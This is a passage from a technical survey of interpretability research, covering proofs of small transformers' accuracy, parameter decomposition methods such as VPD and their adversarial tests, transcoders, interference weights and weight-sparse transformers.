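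One of Gross and colleagues' experiments suggests how well an estimate that assumes independence might work. They replaced the entries of the four leftover matrices with random numbers from the same distribution and multiplied the matrices together. The largest score difference averaged 1.31, which was much closer to the true value of 1.85 than any of the proven bounds but still about 30% too low. The true value was about four standard deviations above the random average, so the leftover matrices had some structure that the researchers had not identified, and the estimate would have missed its effect.

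### Bounding an MLP layer

The transformer in these proofs has no MLP layer. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) studies the MLP layer of small transformers that add two numbers, a and b, modulo 59. These transformers attend equally to both numbers, so they average the numbers' positions on the circle. The angle of this average is half the sum of the two numbers' angles, or differs from that by half a turn. The MLP layer has to double it to get the angle for a + b.

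Each neuron responds mainly to one frequency, is most active at a particular angle φ, and writes to the output at an angle of almost exactly 2φ. Yip and colleagues realised that adding up such neurons approximates an integral over all angles, just as a row of rectangles approximates the area under a curve. The exact integral gives the doubled angle. One formula can therefore describe all the neurons that share a frequency, and the error is the difference between the sum and the integral.

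To bound this error without trying every pair of numbers, the researchers assumed that the curve moves away from the top of each rectangle as steeply as it ever can. They also allowed for the small differences between the neurons' output angles and 2φ. The resulting bounds on the relative error were 0.48 to 0.70 for the four frequencies of their main model. The actual errors, which they measured on all inputs, were 0.03 to 0.05.

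A bound below 1 is better than no explanation, because guessing zero everywhere gives a relative error of 1. But these bounds are more than ten times the actual errors, again because of cancellation. The rectangles overlap in some places and leave gaps in others, so neighbouring errors partly cancel, and Yip and colleagues did not know how to calculate the cancellation efficiently. Their bounds also cover only the output of the MLP layer and don't guarantee the whole model's accuracy.

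### Proofs for group operations

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, proved guarantees much closer to the true accuracy. They trained 100 networks with one hidden layer to combine two rearrangements of five objects into one. Five objects have 120 rearrangements, so there are 14,400 possible pairs.

Their program uses an explanation of the network to build an idealised version of it, then calculates the margin between the right answer's score and the next highest. The idealised network has a symmetry that makes this margin the same for every question, so the program only needs to run it once. The program then bounds how much the original network's scores can differ from the idealised ones. On any question where the margin is larger than this bound, the original network must answer correctly.

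The proof guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. It took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for brute force. For about half of the networks it guaranteed nothing, and many of these did not fit the explanation. In some, the neurons covered only part of a sum that the explanation requires in full. Among the 55% of networks without known deviations from the explanation, the average guaranteed accuracy was 91.7%.

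An earlier explanation of these networks, that each neuron treats certain sets of rearrangements alike, gave a lower bound of 0% on accuracy for every network. Its original supporters had tested it by intervening on the networks. Wu and colleagues repeated these interventions on a network for which the explanation cannot be right, and the results still appeared to support it. Trying to construct a proof therefore revealed a gap in the explanation that the interventions had missed.

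However, a loose bound doesn't show that an explanation is false, because it may only mean that nobody has found a good proof. The earlier explanation does describe a real pattern in the neurons' weights, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that some of the worst-case assumptions in their proof may have been too strong. Their evidence suggests that a tight bound strongly supports an explanation. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents compact proofs as a way to assess the accuracy and simplicity of any mechanistic explanation.

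### Building proofs from learned features

In all these cases, researchers had to work out a proof by hand for each kind of model. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes how to construct a proof, in principle, from a crosscoder, a learned dictionary that reconstructs the activity of many layers from a single list of features. The proof bounds the error in each layer in turn. Each layer adds its own error and multiplies the error it receives by at most a fixed factor, its Lipschitz constant. If this factor is 2 and each layer adds an error of 0.1, the bound after four layers is 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.5.

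The researchers tried this mainly on a 33-million-parameter language model trained on children's stories. They obtained meaningful bounds for single MLP layers but not for the whole model. One difficulty is that several features usually affect the same neuron, and the ReLU of their combined effect can differ from the sum of the ReLUs of their separate effects. On average, the strongest feature accounted for only 30% of the total size of the features' effects on a neuron.

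They therefore trained crosscoders with a penalty on all but the strongest feature at each neuron. This raised the strongest feature's share to 60% with almost no increase in reconstruction error. In the model's middle layer, they then kept only the strongest feature for each neuron and token. With a moderate penalty, this preserved 63% of the performance that the full dictionary recovered, compared with 10% without the penalty.

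The penalty simplifies the dictionary but does not change the model, so anything the dictionary misses remains unexplained. Even with all its features, the dictionary recovered only 13% of the last layer's contribution to the model's predictions, compared with over 90% for the first layer. A better way of combining errors would therefore not be enough to give a useful guarantee for the whole model.

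## Components learned by testing which parts of the weights each input needs

The SVD and NMF do not account for a matrix's inputs or the later layers. If the next layer multiplies one of the matrix's outputs by zero, a component that writes only to that output has no effect on the network, but the SVD may still rank it first.

The SVD can also mix parts that the network uses separately. Suppose a matrix is the sum of two equally strong rank-one parts, which the network needs on different inputs. The two parts write to perpendicular directions but read from directions 60 degrees apart. The SVD can't return these parts, because its components must read from perpendicular directions. Its stronger component reads from the average of the two read directions and writes to the average of the two write directions, while the weaker one uses the differences instead. The stronger component holds 75%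 of the squared weight, but deleting either component damages both original parts.

One-sided NMF can mix such parts too, as it did with the two opposite kinds of frequency detector that feed InceptionV1's boundary detector. A method that tested which parts of the weights each image needs might separate them, because a given edge usually activates only one kind.

Parameter decomposition methods learn components by removing parts of the weights and measuring whether the network's output changes. Ahmad and colleagues did something similar for GPT-2, but with fixed SVD components.

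### From whole networks to rank-one parts

These methods assume that a network doesn't use everything it has learned on every input. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, give the example of a network that stores the fact that the sky is blue. If one direction in the space of all its weights holds this fact, removing that direction should change the output on inputs that need the fact and leave it unchanged on the rest.

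Attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD) aims to find components that add up to the original weights. The network should need as few of them as possible for each input, and each component should be simple, meaning that it has low rank and involves few layers. A component has one number for every weight in the network, so it can represent something spread over several layers. For each input, APD uses gradients to estimate how much every component contributes to the output. It then runs the network using only the k components with the highest estimates and trains them to reproduce the original network's output.

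Braun and colleagues tested APD on three toy networks with known mechanisms, and APD recovered the mechanisms with small errors. In the network that Elhage and colleagues had used to study superposition, APD found one component per feature, which an SVD can't do when there are more features than dimensions.

APD is impractical for larger networks because every component is as big as the network. Ten thousand components for a model with 28 million weights would take 280 billion numbers. The user also has to choose k in advance, APD works only in a narrow range of settings, and its gradient estimates can be poor.

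Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, addressed these problems by using rank-one components, each within a single matrix. They called them subcomponents because a complete mechanism may consist of several. They trained small networks to predict how far each subcomponent can be weakened without changing the output, and tested the predictions by weakening subcomponents at random. These predictions replaced gradient-based estimates of importance and removed the need to choose k. The method solved all of APD's toy problems and two harder ones, but they did not apply it to a language model.

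Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, took that step with a four-layer transformer of 67 million parameters they had trained on text from the Pile. Their new method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), also searches for the most harmful way to remove the supposedly unneeded parts. When they trained a decomposition without this search, they could find removals that made the output worse than random guessing.

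### How the adversarial method works

VPD writes each weight matrix as

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + Δ

where each uvᵀ is a subcomponent that reads the direction v and writes the direction u. The directions need not be perpendicular, and there can be more subcomponents than the rank of the matrix. The model's MLP input matrices have a rank of at most 768, for example, and Bushnaq and colleagues gave each of them 3,072 subcomponents. The remainder Δ is whatever the subcomponents fail to reproduce, so the sum is always exact.

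A separate transformer takes the inputs to all the matrices at once and predicts an importance g between 0 and 1 for each subcomponent at every token position. An importance of 1 means the model needs the subcomponent there, and 0 means removing all or part of it should make no difference. The remainder always has an importance of 0. Based on its listed dimensions, the transformer has about 540 million parameters, eight times as many as the model it helps to explain.

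VPD then multiplies each subcomponent by a mask

m = g + (1 − g)r

where r is a number between 0 and 1. If g is 1, the mask is always 1. If g is 0, the mask equals r and can take any value from 0 to 1. VPD puts the masked matrices into the model, runs it on the text, and uses the KL divergence to compare its predictions with the original ones.

VPD sets r in two ways. Random masking draws it uniformly between 0 and 1. Adversarial masking repeatedly adjusts it in the direction that most increases the KL divergence. During training, this search takes three steps per batch of text, and each batch starts from the previous batch's values.

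Training adjusts the subcomponents and the importance network together to minimise a weighted sum of five terms.

| Term | What it penalises | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial reconstruction | KL divergence under adversarial masks | 0.5 |
| Random reconstruction | KL divergence under random masks | 0.5 |
| Importance | The sum of gᵖ over all subcomponents, averaged over tokens | 0.0002 |
| Frequency | The same sum, with each subcomponent's share multiplied by a logarithm of its total in the batch | 0.0001 |
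| Remainder | The mean square of the entries of Δ | 10,000,000 |

The weights on the loss terms are not comparable, because the terms have very different scales. The exponent p in the importance penalty falls from 2 to 0.4 during training. An importance of 0.1 therefore adds 0.01 to the penalty at the start and 0.40 at the end, which pushes small values towards zero.

The frequency term is meant to discourage a single rank-one subcomponent from doing two unrelated jobs. Suppose the model needs such a subcomponent at 512 positions in a batch, 256 for each job. Splitting it into two, one for each job, wouldn't reduce the importance term, since the total would still be 512. But the frequency term would fall from 512 × log₂(513), or about 4,609, to 2 × 256 × log₂(257), or about 4,099. Bushnaq and colleagues still saw signs of subcomponents that did two different jobs, depending on whether the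 input pointed along the read direction or against it.

### Why every combination has to be removable

Suppose that on some input, subcomponent A adds 5 to an output and subcomponent B subtracts 5. Removing both leaves the output unchanged, so a method that only tests removing them together could classify both as unneeded. But removing A alone lowers the output by 5, and removing half of B raises it by 2.5. VPD also tests such partial removals, so it has to count both as important. This describes the original model more accurately, because the model does compute both contributions and cancel them.

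The stricter test also rules out a decomposition that is only a lookup table. Such a decomposition could have one component for each training text, which gives the right output when it is the only one present and is marked as important for that text alone. A further component, never marked as important, would make the sum equal the original weights. This decomposition reproduces every training output perfectly, but its components have nothing to do with how the model works. It fails when some of the components for other texts stay switched on.

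A decomposition that passes the test lets researchers combine explanations of the model's output on different texts. If one set of subcomponents explains the output on one text and another set explains it on a second, the model should still give the original output on each text when it runs with both sets. Without this property, explaining the output on each text separately wouldn't explain the model as a whole.

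With 9,000 unneeded subcomponents, there are 2⁹⁰⁰⁰ ways to choose which to delete, even before counting partial removals, so no one can test them all. VPD searches for bad combinations but, unlike the proofs for the small transformer, can't guarantee that it has found the worst.

Bushnaq and colleagues also think that requiring a decomposition to pass a perfect test would be too strict. In a model with superposition, circuits that the current input doesn't need still add a little interference. If 100 of them each add 0.1 or −0.1 at random, the total typically has a magnitude of about 1. An adversarial search could remove all the negative contributions and leave a total of about 5. To make this chance interference harder to exploit, they evaluate the decomposition with the same value of r for a subcomponent in every passage of a batch.

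### What was left of the small language model

The decomposition covered all 24 matrices in the attention and MLP layers, which contain 28 million of the model's 67 million parameters, and left the embedding and unembedding unchanged. Of 38,912 subcomponents, 9,972 remained in use after training, and the rest had an average importance of almost zero. At a typical token position, 205 subcomponents had an importance above zero, or about nine per matrix. Of the subcomponents in use, only 848 were in the second of the four layers, compared with 3,709 in the first and 3,472 in the last.

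The table shows how well the model predicts new text with different masks, with the remainder Δ left out. "Pretraining compute recovered" is the share of its training that the original model needed to reach the masked model's cross-entropy.

| Subcomponents kept | Cross-entropy | Pretraining compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Random masks | 2.84 | 26.9% |
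| Importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Importance above 0.1 | 2.95 | 11.3% |
| Each multiplied by its importance | 2.99 | 9.4% |
| Importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

Keeping only the 205 or so subcomponents with an importance above zero raises the cross-entropy by 0.23, which multiplies the perplexity by about 1.26. The original model had already reached that higher cross-entropy after 11.8% of its training. This share is so small because cross-entropy falls quickly early in training and slowly later. Near the end, even a rise of 0.01 is equivalent to losing 17.6% of the compute.

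Pretraining compute recovered is a useful corrective because the last small improvements in loss take most of the training compute and may include rare skills. But it shouldn't be taken literally, since a masked model doesn't necessarily make the same mistakes as a model whose training was stopped early. The percentages may even be overestimates. The original model's learning rate was still high at 11.8% of its training, and a shorter run that lowered the rate on its own schedule would probably have reached a loss of 2.94 sooner.

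Bushnaq and colleagues compare their results with a sparse autoencoder that replaced a single layer of GPT-4 and recovered 10%. VPD recovers 8 to 27% with masks on the whole decomposed model. But the models differ enormously in size, and the comparison assumes that both used their training compute about equally efficiently, so it is weak evidence about which method is better.

They could easily have improved the results of the test that keeps only the important subcomponents by training on it directly. They chose not to because a decomposition can pass this test without describing the original computation, as the lookup table does.

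### How far the model withstands adversarial masks

The figures are much worse when a search chooses the masks. Bushnaq and colleagues ran the search on 128 passages of 512 tokens each, and the KL divergence from the original model grew with the number of search steps.

| Search steps | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

After 20 steps, the masked model could still produce text that made some sense. By 160 steps, its predictions were worse than uniform guessing. Giving all 50,277 tokens in the vocabulary equal probability would produce a divergence of at most 10.8, so a divergence of 25 means that the masked model confidently makes wrong predictions. The search can only weaken subcomponents that the importance network considers at least partly unneeded, so some combinations of these subcomponents do matter.

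It is unclear how much of this comes from faults in the decomposition and how much from accumulated interference. Because the same value of r has to cause damage across all 128 passages, a coincidence in one passage is an unlikely explanation. But the search adjusts one value for each of 38,912 subcomponents, so it may still have fitted peculiarities of the batch. Applying the harmful values to new passages would help distinguish faults from interference.

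Bushnaq and colleagues suggest judging robustness by the removals people might realistically want to make, such as deleting everything related to biology. A mask chosen for that purpose is unlikely to match the worst case for an unrelated text. This standard is reasonable for editing a model but weaker for ruling out hidden behaviour, which requires knowing about the rare cases too. Bushnaq and colleagues also say that the decomposition is less robust than they would like, and they expect that a better search during training would help.

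### Comparison with transcoders

The main alternative is the transcoder, a wider layer trained to imitate an MLP layer. It has many features, called latents, only a few of which are active at a time. In a cross-layer transcoder, latents can write to several later layers. Unlike VPD's subcomponents, a transcoder's latents are not parts of the original weights.

When Bushnaq and colleagues replaced all four MLP layers at once, VPD's version raised the cross-entropy less than either kind of transcoder with a similar number of active parts. This was true whether they counted active parts per matrix, active parts per MLP layer or total active parameters.

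However, they had trained VPD to match the model's final predictions, and the transcoders to match the output of each layer. When they trained transcoders on the final predictions as well, VPD lost its advantage. The result then depended on whether each transcoder received the original model's activity as input, or activity that included the errors introduced by earlier replacements. The table shows the rise in cross-entropy for ordinary, single-layer transcoders and for VPD.

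| Method and training inputs | Tested on original activity | Tested with earlier errors |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoders, original activity | 0.18 at best | 2.9–3.5 |
| Transcoders, earlier errors included | 1.6–2.2 | 0.32 at best |
| VPD | 0.32–0.42 | 0.32–0.42 |

The best transcoders equal or beat VPD in the setting they were trained for and fail badly in the other. They seem to have learned to compensate for a particular pattern of errors, which a faithful copy of an MLP layer would have no need to do. VPD's stability is good evidence that it stays closer to the original computation, even though it doesn't give the lowest loss. (Its figures here are higher than the 0.23 for masking all 24 matrices, a discrepancy that Bushnaq and colleagues don't explain.)

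VPD can also decompose attention layers, which transcoders have struggled with. In the second layer, one query subcomponent and one key subcomponent together make the model attend to recent tokens. Both are active on more than 96% of tokens and span several heads. Removing the query subcomponent greatly reduced attention to recent tokens, while removing others had little effect. An SVD of each head's QK matrix would have split this behaviour into pieces.

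### Whether the same parts appear again

With a larger dictionary, transcoders tend to replace one broad latent with several narrow ones. Because of this, called feature splitting, the number of latents depends more on the dictionary size the researcher chose than on the model. When Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number of available subcomponents from half to four times the original, VPD always used between 6,500 and 7,000. (This count is lower than 9,972 because they used a different threshold.) An apparent case of splitting in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* came from a mathematical error that allowed negative importances.

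Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the decomposition of the same model from different random starts and got different subcomponents, although the number of them may be stable. They matched each subcomponent with the most similar one from another run. The average cosine similarity was 0.52 for read directions, 0.48 for write directions and only 0.28 for whole rank-one matrices, compared with 0.13, 0.13 and 0.01 for untrained subcomponents. With their usual training, transcoders scored 0.81 and cross-layer transcoders scored 0.61, but those trained on final predictions scored lower than VPD's read and write directions.

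This is close to the check that Eckart and Young proposed for test scores, and VPD does poorly on it. Pearce and colleagues retrained their whole digit classifier for each run, and the eigenvectors still had similarities of 0.8 to 0.9 between runs. Bushnaq and colleagues reply that a network may have many equally valid decompositions, so faithfulness matters more than consistency. That may be true, but a researcher who labels a subcomponent has then described only one possible way of dividing up the weights, and another run might divide them differently.

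### Editing the model by hand

Bushnaq and colleagues tested whether the subcomponents are useful for editing by trying to make the model complete every emoticon as a surprised face, such as ":o". This is hard because most colons aren't part of emoticons. They found six subcomponents in one MLP output matrix that respond to the first character of an emoticon and rarely to anything else. They chose one and replaced its write direction with the direction that raises the logit of "o".

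The manual edit worked. It was compared with LoRA adapters, which are low-rank changes to a matrix that are learned from examples. The adapters were trained to predict "o" after the start of an emoticon while changing the surrounding predictions as little as possible. An adapter trained on 10 examples changed predictions in nearby text less than the manual edit did, but changed predictions in other text more. An adapter trained on 947 examples changed both less than the manual edit did.

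Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that they picked a task for which the model has a few dedicated subcomponents. They see manual editing as promising mainly when labelled examples are scarce. However, the decomposition takes a lot of computation. It used 13 billion tokens, a quarter as many as the model's training, and the importance network is eight times the model's size. Multiplying parameters by tokens suggests that this network alone took about twice as much computation as training the original model.

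### An outside test on larger models

In *Linkpost Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, the forum post announcing VPD, the method's developers call parameter decomposition "more-or-less ready" for models that people care about. One reader suggested that the method relies on each component affecting only a few tokens. The reply was that the previous-token subcomponents are active almost everywhere, but that VPD would indeed have trouble separating several circuits in one layer if the model used all of them on every token.

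In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), whose own method is called ASPD, tested VPD on one matrix from each of three larger models. To measure how readable the components are, they gave a language model four passages on which a component is active and one on which another component is active, and asked it to find the odd one out. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. They also removed the components with the strongest effect on a chosen feature and measured how precisely this changed the feature, as a ratio to the result of removing random components. A ratio of 1 means no better than random.

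| Model | Odd one out, VPD | Odd one out, ASPD | Edit precision, VPD | Edit precision, ASPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 37% | 68% | 0.9 | 3.1 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 20% | 62% | 0.5 | 2.7 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 22% | 57% | 0.9 | 6.7 |

On the two largest models, VPD's components scored about at chance for readability, and ignoring low importances didn't change this. But the same step had greatly improved VPD's scores on the 67-million-parameter model, where they were similar to those of transcoders with standard training.

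Cao and colleagues argue that a matrix can be decomposed in many ways and that the weights alone don't show which decomposition the model uses. ASPD therefore ties each component to a feature in the model's activity and trains the components to reproduce the matrix's own output. VPD learns from the model's final predictions, which in a deep model depend on many later layers. This may help explain VPD's failure, although its scores on the larger models rose only to 25% and 24% when Cao and colleagues added a penalty on the matrix's output.

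The test has limits. Cao and colleagues, who developed the competing method, trained VPD on 2 billion tokens, far fewer than the 13 billion in the original experiment. VPD also needs careful tuning for each model. The editing test measures changes in sparse autoencoder features, so it may favour a method that learns its components together with similar features.

ASPD also drops the penalties that make VPD's components add up to the original weights and withstand removal in different combinations. Cao and colleagues found that these penalties had mixed or harmful effects on readability and editing. ASPD's components are therefore easier to read, but they don't have to meet the conditions that make VPD's a faithful account of the weights. Until someone runs the adversarial test on both methods, the comparison shows only that VPD's readability has not yet carried over to large models.

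### Ten thousand parts

Labeling all 9,972 subcomponents by hand would take a person about 60 hours at the pace of Millidge and Black, who spent a little over 20 seconds on each list of words. Bushnaq and colleagues instead had Gemini 3.1 Pro write labels of about eight words from up to 30 examples per subcomponent. Some of the labels are wrong. For example, the labels for two subcomponents omit that they respond mainly to tokens near the start of a text.

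The decomposition gives a shorter description of what the model does at one position, but not of the weights as a whole. Each subcomponent contains 1,536 or 3,840 numbers, depending on the matrix, so the 205 used at one position contain at most 0.8 million. All the subcomponents in use contain between 15 and 38 million numbers, compared with 28 million in the original matrices.

Even a simple prediction can involve many subcomponents. Bushnaq and colleagues traced how the model closes an angle bracket in "< u , v". They searched for a small set of subcomponents that gives the right answer with everything else removed, and found one with 14, but it failed completely under adversarial masks. For the shorter text "< u", the set they found with adversarial masks had 162 subcomponents. The smaller set is much easier to read, but it is misleading as an explanation of the whole computation. It does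 include important parts, since removing two of its subcomponents from the original model reduced the probability of the closing bracket from 55% to 5%.

Labels also don't show how the subcomponents work together. Bushnaq and colleagues drew graphs of how strongly each subcomponent influences others, but no one can compute the model's output from such a graph, because that would require knowing how each neuron's non-linear function combines the subcomponents that feed it. About 10,000 subcomponents form about 50 million possible pairs. Most pairs probably don't interact on any given text, but a reader needs some way to find those that do. Some researchers therefore prune the connections between features instead.

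A small team can manage ten thousand labelled subcomponents, but this model is very small. Nobody knows how the number of subcomponents grows with model size. If it grew in proportion to the number of weights, a model with 8 billion weights would have about 2.8 million subcomponents, and one person working full-time would need almost nine years to read all their labels once.

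## Keeping only the strongest connections between features

Another way to simplify a weight matrix is to keep its largest entries, instead of a few directions, and set the rest to zero. For a given number of nonzero entries, this gives the smallest possible squared error, just as truncation does for a given rank. In the matrix with rows (3, 0) and (4, 5), the two largest entries hold 82% of the squared weight. The result is a list of connections, which is easy to read if every input and output has a meaning. The individual numbers in a residual stream usually have no such meaning, so researchers first look for features and then calculate the connections between them. Most of these connections are weak, like the small weights that Voss and colleagues did not interpret in InceptionV1, and many may serve no purpose.

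### How superposition creates interference weights

Suppose feature A should raise output X and feature B should raise output Y. A writes to the direction (1, 0), which X reads, and B writes to (0.6, 0.8), which Y reads. The strength of a connection is the dot product of the direction written and the direction read, so A to X and B to Y both have a strength of 1. But the two directions overlap, so A also raises Y and B also raises X, each with a strength of 0.6. These accidental connections are called interference weights. As in the toy networks with superposition, they do little harm if A and B are rare.

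Suppose A writes twice as strongly. Its connections to X and Y rise to 2 and 1.2, while the useful connection from B to Y stays at 1. A reader who keeps only the two strongest connections then keeps an accidental one and loses a useful one.

In a large model, interference can make up most of the squared weight. Suppose a feature has one useful connection of strength 1 and 4,095 accidental ones, each the overlap between two random directions in 256 dimensions. The square of such an overlap averages 1/256, so the accidental connections together have about 16 times the squared weight of the useful one. Each is typically only about 0.06, so size would still separate them from the useful one in this idealised case, but useful connections in real models vary in strength.

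Interference also results from low rank. A residual stream of 256 numbers can carry a table of connections with a rank of at most 256. If the useful connections form a table of higher rank, the model can only approximate it, and the errors appear as extra connections.

### Measuring 331 million connections

Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, looked for interference in a one-layer transformer they trained on English text and code. The model has 2.9 million parameters, a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens and a 256-dimensional residual stream. They replaced its MLP layer with a transcoder of 4,096 features and added the transcoder's error back at every token, so the model's outputs did not change.

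They then multiplied the matrices together to get the connections between tokens, positions, features and logits, including those that pass through attention. This gave about 331 million "virtual weights", over 100 times the number of parameters. Unlike the expanded weights of InceptionV1, these weights don't skip any non-linear function, because the researchers left the attention and feature thresholds in place.

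Turner and colleagues counted a virtual weight as interference if it was irrelevant or harmful, and used two measures to decide. The first, effectiveness, estimates the KL divergence that removing the weight would cause. For a connection of strength w to a token's logit, it equals ½w² times the average of s²p(1 − p), where s is the activity of the source and p is the probability the model gives the token. For example, a connection of strength 1 might have a source that is active on one token in a thousand, with s = 1. If p is 0.3 when the source is active, the effectiveness is about 0.0001. If p is 0.0001, the effectiveness is about 2,000 times smaller, although the connection is equally strong.

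The second measure, helpfulness, is the average rise in the loss when the weight is removed. A negative value means that the weight increases the loss on average. Suppose a token has a connection of strength 1 to a possible next token, and the model gives that next token a probability of 0.2. Removing the connection raises the loss by 0.865 when the predicted token comes next, and lowers it by 0.135 when another token does. The connection is therefore helpful if the predicted token comes next more than 13.5% of the time.

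### Whether size separates useful weights from interference

The model can complete "ACETYLCHOLINE" by predicting "E" after "IN". But the strongest direct connection from "IN" is to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data, so this connection can only make the predictions worse. It is about a thousand times less effective than the most effective connections from "IN". Ranking the connections by effectiveness instead of strength moves "E" up to second place, behind "T", which follows "IN" more often.

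For "IN", a connection's strength is a poor guide to its effectiveness, partly because strength varies so little. The median connection is about a third as strong as the strongest, while the median effectiveness is 10,000 times smaller than the maximum. Strength is a good guide for other units. For example, the strongest connections of a feature for Chinese text lead to the Chinese full stop and to parts of Chinese characters, and these connections are helpful.

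Large connections can also cancel. One feature responds to line breaks in repeated blocks of code, but its strongest positive inputs come from positions in the text. A second set of position inputs, arriving through attention, cancels most of this effect. Whitespace tokens matter more, because line breaks weakly excite the feature while some others strongly inhibit it. Someone who kept only the strongest positive connections would wrongly conclude that the feature detects position.

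Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Insights*, also found that the size of a connection needs checking. They treated a connection as meaningful only if it was far stronger than the others, and used these outliers to list the tokens expected to activate each transcoder feature. When they ran the model, some of the listed tokens did not activate the feature, so they discarded those. They had no such check for the tokens that a feature promotes in the output, which is where the connection from "IN" to "utions" is misleading.

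### Removing the ineffective weights

Turner and colleagues removed virtual weights, starting with the least effective, and measured the loss on new text. The complete model's loss was 3.38.

| Share of virtual weights kept | Approximate number | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 182 million | 0.0001 |
| 30% | 99 million | 0.011 |
| 15% | 50 million | 0.070 |

Removing the smallest weights first did far more damage at every level. Even ranking by effectiveness left many weights to examine, since 15% of the virtual weights is still 17 times the number of parameters in the original model. Keeping only 1%, roughly the original number of parameters, made performance much worse.

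Measuring the helpfulness of every weight would have taken too much computation, so they removed weights one at a time from a random sample of 7,765 rather than removing all the harmful weights at once. About 48% were helpful on average, 13% had no effect, and the rest were harmful. The total harm was only about 8% of the total help, so most of the harmful weights must matter very little. In a separate sample, the most effective weights were all helpful, but those of moderate effectiveness included both helpful and harmful ones.

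In the larger sample, the most helpful 2.4% of the weights accounted for 90% of the total benefit, and 13.6% accounted for 99%. These shares assume that the effects of removing single weights add up, which they may not. Keeping 2.4% would still leave about 8 million connections, more than the model's 2.9 million parameters.

The researchers attribute this to the choice of features and suspect that the model would look sparser if it were described in terms such as languages or parts of speech. That is possible, but they don't have such a description yet, and the same explanation could be given for any model that turned out not to be sparse. The example of "IN" and "utions" doesn't depend on the transcoder, since both ends of the connection are tokens.

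### Training with most weights set to zero

Another approach is to prevent the small weights from forming. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on Python code and, after every update, set all but the largest entries of each matrix to zero. They began with nearly all weights in use and gradually reduced the number, to about one in 1,000 in the sparsest models. Each neuron then has only a few connections, which makes the model less likely to spread a concept over many neurons.

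To measure interpretability, they wrote 20 tasks in which the model chooses between two continuations, such as a single or a double quotation mark to close a string. For each task they searched for the smallest circuit, a set of neurons and channels with the connections between them, that kept the task loss at 0.15. They fixed everything outside the circuit at its average activity. At equal pretraining loss, the sparse model's circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of the dense model's.

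The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark of either kind, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the string. The circuit's two neurons and two attention channels have 41 connections in total across the model, so even someone who didn't know the task might be able to trace the circuit.

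A second circuit decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text, so the signal should weaken as the list grows. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the complete model would fail on long nested lists, and it did. This is better evidence than a low task loss, because the prediction concerned inputs they had not used to find the circuit. However, they chose to examine circuits that looked simple, and each took about a day of work.

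Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation, both in training and in use, as dense models of similar ability. In a model of fixed size, removing more weights makes circuits smaller but predictions worse. Making the model larger while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improves both, but Gao and colleagues had difficulty keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They think such models are unlikely ever to match the most capable models. As a partial remedy, they trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with maps between the two models' activity. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark, the dense model's answer changed too, but these results are preliminary.

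### Small circuits that the model does not use

A search for the smallest circuit can also find one that the complete model doesn't rely on. Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the experiments on three English tasks. Sparse models usually had smaller circuits, but on the task of telling questions from statements, the advantage was smaller and appeared in only some of the sparse models.

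Drori then searched for a circuit that performs a nonsense task, predicting "when" after a woman's name and "is" after a man's. About 30 nodes were enough for over 95% accuracy, compared with about 10 for predicting "she" or "he". The model would not have learned the nonsense task in training, so the search must have assembled this circuit from parts with other uses.

In another test, the model had to choose "him" or "her" to match the first of two names. In the examples used for the search, the names always had opposite genders, so choosing the pronoun that didn't match the second name also worked. Many of the 77 successful searches found only this shortcut and failed almost completely when both names had the same gender. The complete model was right on 81% of those prompts, so it can't have been relying on the shortcut.

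These results are evidence against the search method rather than against sparse training. Drori also set omitted nodes to zero, while Gao and colleagues set them to their averages. Using zeros gives smaller circuits but may be less faithful. A reader of the post suggested removing random or deliberately harmful subsets of the omitted nodes, as in parameter decomposition. Nobody has yet shown that sparse models keep their advantage under that test.

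### Explaining one weight at a time

A circuit explains a weight's role in one task, but the same weight may do something else on other text. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim therefore tested single MLP weights across samples of each model's training distribution, or a close substitute. They set a weight to zero, found the tokens where the predictions changed most, and had a language model write up to 100 short programs to identify such tokens. For one weight, the best program checked whether the current word was "import" or "from".

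To score a program, they restored the weight only on the tokens where the program applied. The program passed if this undid at least 75% of the damage, restoring the weight on all other tokens undid at most 25%, and the program applied to no more than half of all tokens. The table shows the share of nonzero weights that passed on the text used to write the programs, on new text, and on ten further samples under a stricter statistical test.

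| Model | Same text | New text | Ten samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, children's stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, children's stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M, dense | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The ICML 2026 abstract, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, gives the figures for new text, which are 17–35% for sparse models and 5–9% for dense ones. The 12–31% in the later preprint's abstract matches none of these columns. The strictest test is the fairest, because much of the dense models' apparent success depended on which text the researchers happened to sample.

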